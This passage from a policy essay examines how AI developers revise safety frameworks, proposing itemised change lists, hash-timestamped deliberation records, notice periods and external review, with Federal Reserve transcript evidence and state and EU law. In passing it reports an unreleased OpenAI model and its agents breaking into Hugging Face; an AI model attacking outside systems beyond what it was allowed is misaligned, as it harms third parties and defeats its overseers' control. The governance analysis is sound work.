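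When a company completely rewrites its framework, it should list each old commitment and state what happened to it. Zhu counted 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A 69-row table stating whether Anthropic had kept, changed, moved or dropped each one would have been far shorter than the account it published, and would also have shown what happened to the security audits.

A duty to itemise changes would be least useful where commitments are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". A company can lower its standard for "acceptable" risk without editing its framework, so it would have no change to list. The duty might also encourage vagueness, because a company that makes few precise promises has few changes to report. This strengthens the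 case for setting a legal minimum for what frameworks contain.

OpenAI's next revision will be a good test of how complete a voluntary account can be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The company had just found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has thus given its reasons before outsiders can see the changes. Outsiders can save the current text now and list its commitments, including the discretionary clause that replaced the 2023 promise of outside access. They can then check what OpenAI publishes about each one.

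## Dated records of internal deliberation

Even a complete itemised list shows only what a company changed. To judge why the company made a change, an auditor needs to know when someone first proposed it, on what grounds, who objected, and what the company knew about its next model at the time. A company can explain all this after the revision, but by then it knows which version of events looks best, and its staff may misremember the order of events. A dated record is a document written at the time of the decision, with a date that an outsider can verify. Staff could still have slanted it, but they couldn't have adjusted it to fit what happened later.

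Disputes over several of Anthropic's revisions depend on facts that only dated records of internal deliberation could establish. Outsiders don't know who first suggested excluding insiders from the security standard in May 2025, or whether the people who reworded the AI research threshold in July 2026 had seen an estimate close to the old limit. They also have only Karnofsky's word that he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025.

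Later explanations are especially likely to leave out objections, because an announcement normally gives the view that won. Suppose a security engineer warned that a new exclusion would also let in outside hackers. Outsiders who read the internal records would learn whether anyone had answered the engineer, and a reply with test results would show that the company had considered the danger.

### What a record should contain

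The company could open a record when someone formally proposes a change and complete it when the board decides. The record doesn't need to be a transcript of every conversation to be useful.

| Minimum contents | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Date of the first proposal, with the old and proposed wording | Match the proposal to the eventual revision |
| Reasons, and the evidence available that day | Compare them with the reasons in the announcement |
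| Test results, informal findings and forecasts for the next model, with its planned release date | See whether the old rule was about to bind |
| Expected cost of keeping the commitment, in money or delay | Judge how much pressure the company was under |
| Objections, alternatives and the replies to them | See whether the company considered a replacement that was equally strict |
| Who decided, when, and what they had read | Tell whether the decision-makers knew what the proposal's author knew |

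A company would most like to omit the forecasts and the cost, but a record without them can mislead even if everything in it is accurate. For example, a memo from May might correctly criticise a biology test but leave out that an early version of the next model had done alarmingly well on that test in April. The record can identify people by role rather than by name, since an auditor rarely needs to know which engineer objected.

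### Proving a date without publishing the text

Few companies would publish a proposal while still debating it. A company can prove the proposal's date without publishing it by using a cryptographic commitment, which relies on the same kind of hash that Zhu published for framework files.

1. The company saves the finished memo as a file, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*, of a fixed length.
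2. It computes *d* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "followed by". The result, called a digest, is 64 characters long however long the memo is.
3. It sends *d* to a timestamping service. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, the service returns a signed statement that *d* existed at a certain time. The service never sees the memo. The company can also publish *d* in a public log.
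4. When it wants to prove the date, the company releases *m*, *r* and the signed statement. Anyone can compute H(*r* ‖ *m*) and check that it equals *d*.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the text. Without it, suppose the memo were a standard form and a rival knew everything in it except which of 50 rules would change and the proposed day of the year. There would be only 18,250 possible memos (50 × 365), and a laptop could hash them all in under a second and find the match. With a 256-bit random number in front of the text, the rival would also have to guess that number, which has far too many possible values to try.

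The company can't swap in a different memo later. It would need two texts with the same digest, and finding such a pair for SHA-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a sextillion (10²¹) attempts a second, that is roughly 11 billion years. The timestamp is weaker, because someone who stole the service's signing key could forge an old date. Also publishing the digest somewhere that many people keep copies is therefore safer.

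Suppose an invented company replaces a biology test a year after one of its researchers proposed it.

| Date | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | A researcher proposes replacing the test because experts dispute 14% of its answer key | Nothing |
| 11 March 2025 | The company gets the memo's digest timestamped and publishes it | A 64-character code and a date |
| 20 January 2026 | A new model gets a score that would block its release | Nothing |
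| 10 March 2026 | The company replaces the test and releases the memo and the random number | The memo, which matches the code |

Outsiders now know that the criticism existed ten months before the inconvenient result, so the company can't have invented it in response. They can also check the answer key themselves.

Outsiders don't know whether the researcher meant what the memo said, whether anyone with authority read it, or whether it caused the revision. The company may have ignored the proposal until January and then found it useful, in which case the company capitulated even though the criticism was sound. The record should therefore also cover what happened between the proposal and the decision.

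### Choosing which memo to reveal

The company might also have written several conflicting memos. In March 2025 it could have timestamped one that called the test flawed, one that called it reliable, one that asked for a stricter pass mark and one that called it redundant. A year later it could release whichever suited its decision. The other three would remain unreadable codes, because the random numbers that protect the company's secrets would also prevent outsiders from seeing that the memos conflict. Twelve memos would cover four possible decisions with three possible reasons each, and a language model could write them in minutes.

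Stockpiling memos that question different tests, then disclosing only the useful one, destroys the value of the evidence in the same way as measuring twenty outcomes in a trial and reporting the best. Suppose a company that really had found a test mistaken would have an early memo half the time, and a company that capitulated would have one 5% of the time. Seeing the memo then divides the odds of capitulation by ten. If stockpiling lets the company that capitulated produce a memo half the time too, seeing one doesn't change the odds.

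A numbered, append-only log makes stockpiling visible. The company adds each digest to a public list, and each entry also includes a hash of the one before:

Lₙ = H(*n* ‖ *dₙ* ‖ Lₙ₋₁)

If the company later alters or deletes entry 12, L₁₂ changes, and so does every value after it. Anyone who saved a later value can detect the tampering. Web browsers rely on similar public logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to help catch fraudulent website certificates.

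When the company opens entry 41, readers can see that it added entries 38 to 49 on the same day and ask what the other eleven contain. The company could ignore that question unless the framework required it to log every formal proposal to change a commitment and, when it changes a commitment, to open every entry about that commitment. If the company claims to have lost the random number for an entry, nobody can verify the corresponding memo, and an auditor should treat the entry as an unexplained gap.

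A log can't show a proposal that nobody entered, so managers could agree on a change in conversation and have someone write the memo afterwards. A company could also keep two logs and show them to different people, unless it regularly published the log's latest value where everyone could compare it. Someone with access to the company's emails and calendars could look for missing entries, but the public couldn't.

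### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

People may argue differently when they expect others to read their arguments. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. When every seat is full, the committee consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks, and twelve of these 19 members vote at any meeting. Three weeks after each meeting, the committee publishes minutes that summarise the arguments, mostly without names.

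Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, while the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee agreed to publish the old transcripts and later decided to publish new ones too, with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would know with what they said once they expected publication.

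Transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings show far more disagreement than its votes do. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) found that the official dissent rate was 7.5% while Alan Greenspan was chairman, but that members disagreed about the short-term interest rate roughly 30% of the time in discussion. An auditor who saw only an AI company's board votes would probably miss most of the debate too.

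Greenspan had opposed publishing the transcripts, telling Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with his interest rate proposals after 1993, even after adjusting for economic conditions and forecasts. It found no effect on votes, which had been public all along, as one would expect if the transcripts were the cause.

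The unadjusted figures are less clear. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted dissents by voting members in 32 meetings before the change and 32 after it.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken dissents | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Spoken dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |

Dissenting votes fell even more steeply than spoken dissents, although publishing transcripts revealed nothing new about votes. Something else, such as the arrival of more moderate members, was probably also reducing disagreement. The case against publishing transcripts therefore depends heavily on how well Meade and Stasavage adjusted for other influences.

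Swank and colleagues suspect that some of the debate moved elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited governors privately before meetings. Later Greenspan used the Board's Monday session, which Meyer described as a truer exchange of ideas than the next day's prepared speeches. The regional presidents weren't included, which fits the counts, since spoken dissents fell by 71% among governors but only 29% among presidents. But Meyer joined after 1993, so he couldn't say from experience whether the private talks were new.

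Publication also seems to have made members prepare better. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) separates the review of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the freer discussion of policy that follows. In the policy discussion, members gave longer speeches and talked to each other less after 1993. The average member spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

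Other things changed in those years, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with members who had about 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve. Newcomers should react more strongly to publicity because they have more of a reputation to build.

| Change for newcomers relative to veterans | Economic review | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
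| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not estimated | +3.5% |

The extra numbers are a sign of discipline, meaning that members prepared more because outsiders would judge them. The drop in questions and dissent is a sign of conformity. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in the economic review, and their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up those topics more than before. Hansen's team concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

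Neither half of that finding is secure. The researchers predicted dissent from the topics members discussed, and when they used Meade's direct coding of dissent instead, the result wasn't statistically significant. They also ran a placebo test using October 1990 as the date of the change. In that test, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic review rose by a similar amount, though not significantly, which suggests that some of the rise might have happened without the change.

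Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, covered a longer period, 1978 to 2007, and measured the share of sentences containing terms associated with reasoning. The share rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it. But the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987, and publication had no significant effect once they controlled for leadership and other factors. Their measure can detect whether members gave reasons, but not whether anyone withheld an objection.

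Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) studied 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among presidents. In the paper's statistical model, members still made the right recommendation more often overall, though they did better in recessions and worse in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and impartial suppressed their own leanings towards high or low rates. The finding that recommendations improved depends on the model's assumption that each state of the economy has one correct policy.

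If staff expect records of their deliberations to be published, a company might decide more carefully but record fewer objections. An auditor would then have less information, and a unanimous record would be weak evidence that everyone had agreed.

### Fitting the records to an AI company

The chilling effect could well be stronger at AI companies than it was at the Federal Reserve. A Fed governor's full term is fourteen years, while a company can dismiss an employee who writes an embarrassing objection. The employee may also own shares whose value depends on the next release. Companies can also move the argument into private conversations more easily. The Fed's rate-setting committee follows a policy close to the federal law on open meetings, which discourages the whole group from settling matters beforehand, and companies have no such constraint.

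Delayed release is the obvious remedy, but the Federal Reserve's five-year delay, which seems to have worked tolerably well there, is too long for AI safety frameworks. The public would have to wait until September 2028 to read the debate over Anthropic's first framework and until February 2031 to read the debate over version 3.0. The Bank of England's eight-year delay is even longer. A delay of a year or two would be far more useful, but the American evidence can't show how people would behave under it.

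As a compromise, a company that revises its framework could publish an unattributed summary of the main arguments and objections, similar to the Federal Reserve's minutes, and keep the full record sealed and timestamped for later release or for a reviewer to read. Whoever wrote the summary would be tempted to soften it, but would know that someone could eventually compare it with the full record.

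Trade secrets need a different treatment, because some forecasts and security details stay sensitive for years. The company can hash each section of the record separately, with its own random number, and then timestamp a hash of the combined digests:

*D* = H(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ *d*₃ ‖ *d*₄)

If the third section contains the forecasts, the company releases the other three sections with their random numbers, and only the digest *d*₃ for the third. Readers can recompute *D* to confirm that the company hasn't altered the released sections, and they can see that it has withheld one. The same method lets a company show which commitment each entry in its log concerns without revealing the rest of the entry.

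The legal objections are harder to resolve. In the United States, confidential requests for legal advice are privileged, and a company that shows them to an outsider will usually lose that protection. To avoid this, the company can put legal advice in a separate document and note in the record only that it received some. But managers may then copy a lawyer into awkward discussions and call all of it legal advice. An auditor should be wary of a record whose sections on cost and timing are entirely privileged.

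Courts could order the company to disclose the rest of the record, timestamped or not, and a careful log of objections would help anyone suing the company after an accident. Lawyers may therefore advise managers to write down less. But companies already produce candid documents that come out in court. In 2024, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI led both sides to publish emails that the founders had exchanged between 2015 and 2018 about money and control of the organisation. Those emails are informative partly because nobody wrote them for the public. They are still a poor substitute for regular records, because each side chose the ones that helped its case and the public waited more than five years to read them.

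Some authors would write for outside readers however the company arranged disclosure, but this is harder to do convincingly when the record has to contain specific claims that could turn out wrong. "The test is imperfect" would be consistent with almost any later decision. Readers could check both claims in "Experts dispute 14% of the answer key, and we expect the autumn model to pass under either version", and the second would embarrass the company if the model then failed the old version.

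No leading developer is known to publish timestamped records of its debates about framework changes. Anthropic's archive of safety goals preserves what the company decided and when, but not the arguments. A legal duty to keep old versions of a framework wouldn't preserve the arguments either, unless it also covered the proposals and objections behind each version.

Timestamping new proposals would cost almost nothing and would require a company to publish only a string of characters. A timestamp obtained today proves only that a document exists today, so it can't show when an older proposal was written. If Anthropic released Karnofsky's early memos now, outsiders would need other evidence of the memos' age, such as a copy that someone outside the company had received in 2025.

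## Advance notice and the legal duties on revision

Dated records help outsiders judge a revision after the company has made it. A notice period between publishing a revision and putting it into effect lets them examine it while the old rule still applies. It also makes weakening a rule less useful as a way to allow an imminent release. For example, a change that takes effect in two months can't permit a release next week.

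| When the company publishes a change | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Before it takes effect | Save the old text, ask for evidence and object while the company still has to follow the old rule |
| On the day it takes effect | Know which rule governs today's decisions, and criticise the change |
| Afterwards | Reconstruct what happened, perhaps after a release under a rule they had never seen |

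### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

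A company could therefore loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the new rule on 1 July, though at some legal risk. By the day of release, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, and it must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. A summary that concealed the new rule might break that ban, but the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

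Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of the smallest covered company's yearly revenue, and a delayed release could easily cost more. A company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

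SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation that they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. For example, an employee might know that managers discussed only the release date when they changed the framework, although the published justification blames a faulty test. A false justification could count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the employee could probably report it safely, though not to the press. But a company that openly admitted to giving in to pressure would satisfy the rule, because the rule requires a justification without setting a standard for how good it must be.

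The European Union's code of practice is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For those that sign, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out duties that give regulators much more information than California's do.

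A signatory must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to each update within five business days of approving it. The update must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. The signatory must also assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that it isn't following the framework or that the framework has become inadequate. The assessment must cover any breaches since the previous assessment and the reasons for them. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic might have been out of compliance before version 2.2, and Anthropic would have had to report any such breach in an assessment like this.

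Under the code, a company's framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office can therefore check whether a company loosened a tier shortly before it expected to reach it, which outsiders couldn't do for Anthropic's threshold change in July 2026. On request, the company must show the office the key decisions in its risk assessment. The public may see far less, because signatories have to publish a summary of the framework only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

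The code comes closest to requiring notice when a company creates a framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office would then have the text for about a week before the release. The code sets no such deadline for updates, so a signatory could apparently approve an update that loosens its framework the day before a release and send it to the AI Office within the following week.

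New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's 30-day rule almost word for word.

| | California | EU code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a change | 30 days | 5 business days | 30 days |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| Explanation | A justification | How and why the framework changed | A justification |
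| Regular review | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if needed | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None in the code itself | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York could go further without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the act, including rules that add reporting and publication duties. The office could probably use this power to require an itemised list of changes, but a compulsory wait would be harder to justify as a reporting duty. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

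### Enforcement and the threat of federal preemption

The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies.

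The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If so, even a state with subpoena power may struggle to reconstruct a company's decisions.

The state laws may not last. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warns that both could conflict with an executive order by President Trump, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate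 draft that would also override them and would give the federal government power to block unsafe models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode it without creating a duty on revisions, the 30-day rule could disappear.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", so it can apply a version the day it publishes it, without advance notice. This promise is still stricter than California's rule. For Anthropic's separate compliance framework, Zhu reports that the company promises only a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. When Anthropic moves a commitment from the policy to the compliance framework, the public can therefore learn of later changes to that commitment more slowly.

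Other developers' revisions also show how little warning outsiders can expect.

- OpenAI published its second Preparedness Framework the day before it released o3.
- Google DeepMind explained version 3.0 in an announcement that came out with the new text.
- Microsoft promises to discuss improvements at least once a year, so outsiders know roughly how often to look for changes but not what they will be.
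- xAI published no explanation when it dropped its honesty threshold in June 2026. If that was a material modification, SB 53 required a justification within 30 days.
- Zhu dates Meta's unannounced replacement of version 1.1 to March 2025, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 1.1 to 14 July. A notice period would mean little if outsiders couldn't tell when it had started.

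METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that want to satisfy both the EU code and SB 53. Its summary commits developers to an assessment at least once a year and to updates when circumstances change materially, but sets no waiting period before an update takes effect. METR says it would recommend something different if there were no regulations to meet.

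No leading developer is known to promise a fixed notice period before loosening its framework. Companies sometimes reveal that a revision may be coming. OpenAI's plan to rewrite the Preparedness Framework became public in August 2026, and Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it might rewrite its policy. Such warnings give outsiders time to save the current text, but they don't include a draft that outsiders could criticise.

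### A release with and without notice

Suppose a framework bars a company from releasing any model that scores above 70 on a biology test until the company has added safeguards that take three months to build. The company plans to release a model on 1 June.

| Date | No notice period | 60 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | The model scores 74, and the safeguards would be ready on 10 August | The same |
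| 20 May | The company raises the limit to 80, with immediate effect | The company publishes the same change, to take effect on 19 July |
| 1 June | The company releases the model without the safeguards | The old limit still applies, so the company can't release the model |
| 19 July | | The new limit applies, and the company can release the model |

Raising the limit saves the company 70 days of delay without a notice period but only 22 with one, because the company then has to wait until 19 July. Managers might decide that 22 days aren't worth the criticism and finish the safeguards instead.

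More generally, let *D* be the delay that the old rule would cause, *N* the notice period and *a* the number of days between publishing the change and the planned release. If *N* is greater than *a*, the change saves

*D* − (*N* − *a*)

days, or nothing if the result is negative. Here that is 70 − (60 − 12) = 22.

A notice period also gives a rule little protection when following the rule would delay a release for much longer than the notice period. By this formula, if the safeguards took two years to build, the old rule would delay the release by about 708 days, and changing it would still save about 660 of those days. Sixty days' notice would have done little to protect Anthropic's old promise to pause, since Karnofsky thought that meeting the security standard might require a pause of years. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay for economic rules would have protected the promise better,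 but it would also keep a mistaken rule in force for several generations of models.

Sixty days' notice would still have affected some real revisions.

| Revision | Published | In force after 60 days | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second framework | 15 April 2025 | 14 June 2025 | Little, since the new clause about rivals didn't affect o3 or o4-mini |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 13 July 2025 | The old rule on insiders would have applied to Claude Opus 4 on its release date |
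| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 25 April 2026 | The old policy would have covered the first Mythos-class models for two months |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 6 September 2026 | The August Risk Report would have used the April wording of the AI research threshold |

Version 2.2 is the clearest example of what a 60-day notice period would have changed. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, use its clause on interim protections, or delay the release of Claude Opus 4 by 52 days. Greenblatt published his objections on 23 May, the day after the release, so Anthropic would have had 51 days to answer them before the exclusion took effect.

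### What notice adds to the evidence

An auditor can also use a notice period to date a decision without seeing internal records. If a company loosens its framework on 19 July after giving 60 days' notice, it had settled the text by 20 May, so test results from June can't have prompted the change. Forecasts and informal tests from before 20 May could still have prompted it.

Notice would also make a late loosening less suspicious. In the earlier illustration, the probability of a loosening just before its trigger was 0.6 if the company capitulated and 0.1 otherwise, giving a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose only a fifth of the companies that would capitulate see the problem 60 days ahead, but half of those making honest corrections do. The probabilities of a loosening that takes effect before the trigger then fall to 0.12 and 0.05, and the ratio falls to 2.4. An auditor who started at even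 odds would put the chance of capitulation at 71%, not 86%. The figures are invented, but they show why an honest company might want a notice rule.

### Ways round the rule

A company could announce changes that loosen its framework long before it needed them, perhaps ten every quarter, and adopt only those that turned out to be useful. To discourage this, a framework could make an announced change lapse if the company doesn't adopt it within a month after the notice period ends. Withdrawn proposals should stay on the public record so that readers can see how many the company made.

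Broad discretion is harder to prevent. Once a company has given notice that it is replacing a fixed limit with "a level that the safety team considers appropriate", it can change the level whenever it likes without further notice. Outsiders should treat the new clause itself as the important loosening and challenge it during the notice period.

Managers could also put off finding that a model has crossed a threshold. In the biology example, postponing the test until 19 July would also postpone the release, so the company would gain nothing. But if a threshold covers models that the company uses only in-house, the company could put off the finding without delaying a release, and keep using the model while it waited for the looser rule.

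One remedy is to hold each model, until its release, to the version of the framework in force when the company starts training it. Any later loosening would apply only to the next model. To loosen the rules for a particular model, managers would then have to foresee the need before training began. They could still dispute when training started, or whether a heavily modified model was new, so a framework would have to define the start of training and what counts as a new model.

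### Emergencies

Sometimes following a rule would be dangerous. Suppose a framework requires a company to publish the full results of its jailbreak tests, and the latest results would let anyone defeat the safeguards on models already in use. The company should be able to withhold those results immediately. Clinical trial rules have a similar exception for immediate hazards.

Unless the emergency exception is narrow, companies will use it to avoid the notice requirement. It should cover only cases where following the old rule for the next 60 days would increase the danger to the public. A rival's launch or a missed sales target wouldn't qualify. The company should announce the emergency change immediately, without revealing the dangerous details, and the change should expire after 30 days unless the company has also started the ordinary notice process.

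Exceptions to advance notice can become common. US federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, but they can skip this step for "good cause". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without a published proposal, often citing that exception. Some of those cases were surely real emergencies, but an AI company that decided for itself what counted as an emergency would have at least as much freedom to skip advance notice.

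### Whether only loosenings should wait

A compulsory wait would be harmful if it delayed better protection. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra only a few days after testing it, and a compulsory wait could have delayed that restriction until October. The obvious solution is to let companies tighten a rule immediately and make them wait only when they want to loosen one.

That would still delay about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced. Some of the old rules were probably mistaken, and the problems they caused would continue during the wait. As with outside approval, the delay would matter little for a rewrite that took a year, but it would be harder to justify when the company wanted to change a faulty test that gave it no information about danger.

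Critics could also use the notice period to organise a campaign. A company might then keep a bad rule to avoid two months of hostile headlines, or write vaguer rules from the start. Pressure could come from the other side too, such as from a customer demanding a faster release. But the company wouldn't need anyone's consent, so it could still make a change it thought right on the planned date. If its reasons were weak, two months of criticism could help outsiders see that.

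Mixed changes make the rule harder to apply. A company might replace testing every model every six months with testing only its publicly released models every three months. If it calls the revision a tightening, it can stop testing its in-house models immediately. Zhu's rule of coding any mixed change as a weakening would prevent this, but it would also delay the more frequent tests.

A better solution is to keep both versions in force during the notice period. The company would test its public models every three months and all its other models every six. Nobody would have to classify the revision, because the company would follow the stricter requirement on each point. Even an overlooked or undisclosed loosening would not take effect until the notice period ended, since the old text would still bind the company.

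Following both versions would take extra work and would occasionally be impossible, for example if the old version requires a company to publish certain test results and the new one forbids it. The old version should then prevail, unless the emergency exception applies. Such conflicts should be uncommon, because a company can usually run the tests and get the approvals that each version requires.

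Anthropic could introduce a notice period by amending the sentence about publishing "prior to or on" the effective date. If a company promised advance notice in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty against the company for breaking that promise. The promise would also have to require notice before its own removal, or the company could delete it without warning.

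## External review of amendments

During a notice period, outsiders can base their criticism of a revision only on what the company has published. A reviewer with access to the company's files could check much more, and could publish a conclusion without publishing the files. But a company that describes an amendment as "externally reviewed" could mean any of four things.

### Four things a reviewer could certify

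| What the reviewer certifies | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|
| The list of changes is complete | Both versions, including redacted passages, and any other document that took over a commitment |
| The company's account of the process and dates is true | Drafts, emails, board papers and minutes, and the people involved |
| The company complied with the old version until the change | Test results, approvals and security records for every model the old version covered |
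| The new version is at least as protective | The company's threat models, and its results and forecasts for current and coming models |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a reviewer could use into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence covers its written processes and internal reports. Operational evidence comes from watching and interviewing staff, and technical evidence comes from the models and computer systems.

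Checking the list of changes requires little access to internal records, and Zhu did most of it from public files. Checking the dates requires more access, because board minutes show who approved a change but may not show what the directors knew about the next model.

Compliance with the old version of a framework is easy to forget once a new one is in force. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it reported four shortfalls from its own review. Evaluations had finished three days late. Anthropic had replaced some of its tests of model autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. The new version changed or clarified the relevant rule in three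 of the four cases. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk. An outside reviewer could have checked that judgement and looked for other shortfalls.

The hardest question is whether a new version is as protective as the old one. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August Risk Report then stated that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but don't meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. In its changelog, Anthropic said the revision tracked the threat better, but a reviewer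 would need the test results and weapons expertise to judge that claim.

### What companies submit to outsiders now

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but they cover its Risk Reports, not amendments to its policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must send the report to an outside reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

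A full review is required only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so its next report, due by February 2027, may be the first to need one. The requirement may not apply, however, because it depends on a model having crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its declaration on the overall pace of progress.

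The roughly annual procedural check could at most confirm that the board approved an amendment and consulted the trust. Homewood and colleagues cited Anthropic's promise of such checks in May 2025, but the company had not posted any results on its policy page by July 2026.

The trust could partly fill this gap without any change to the policy. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report or any section of one. The August report has a section on changes to the policy, so the trustees could send that section to a reviewer, but only after the changes had taken effect. Mowshowitz notes that they had not requested a review of the August report and suggests that they request one next time.

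Other developers promise less. Homewood and colleagues report that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has also committed to compliance reviews, and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. They cite no such commitment from Google DeepMind, whose AGI Safety Council is internal. Signatories of the EU's code send their updates to the AI Office but don't need its approval. No leading developer appears to submit its amendments to an outsider for a published opinion.

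METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best evidence of what such an opinion might look like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who estimated the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

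Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic questioned them again and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, an error that readers of the public report could not have found. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use.

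METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which gave some protection against a veto, because people would have asked why the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

### Private previews of version 3.0

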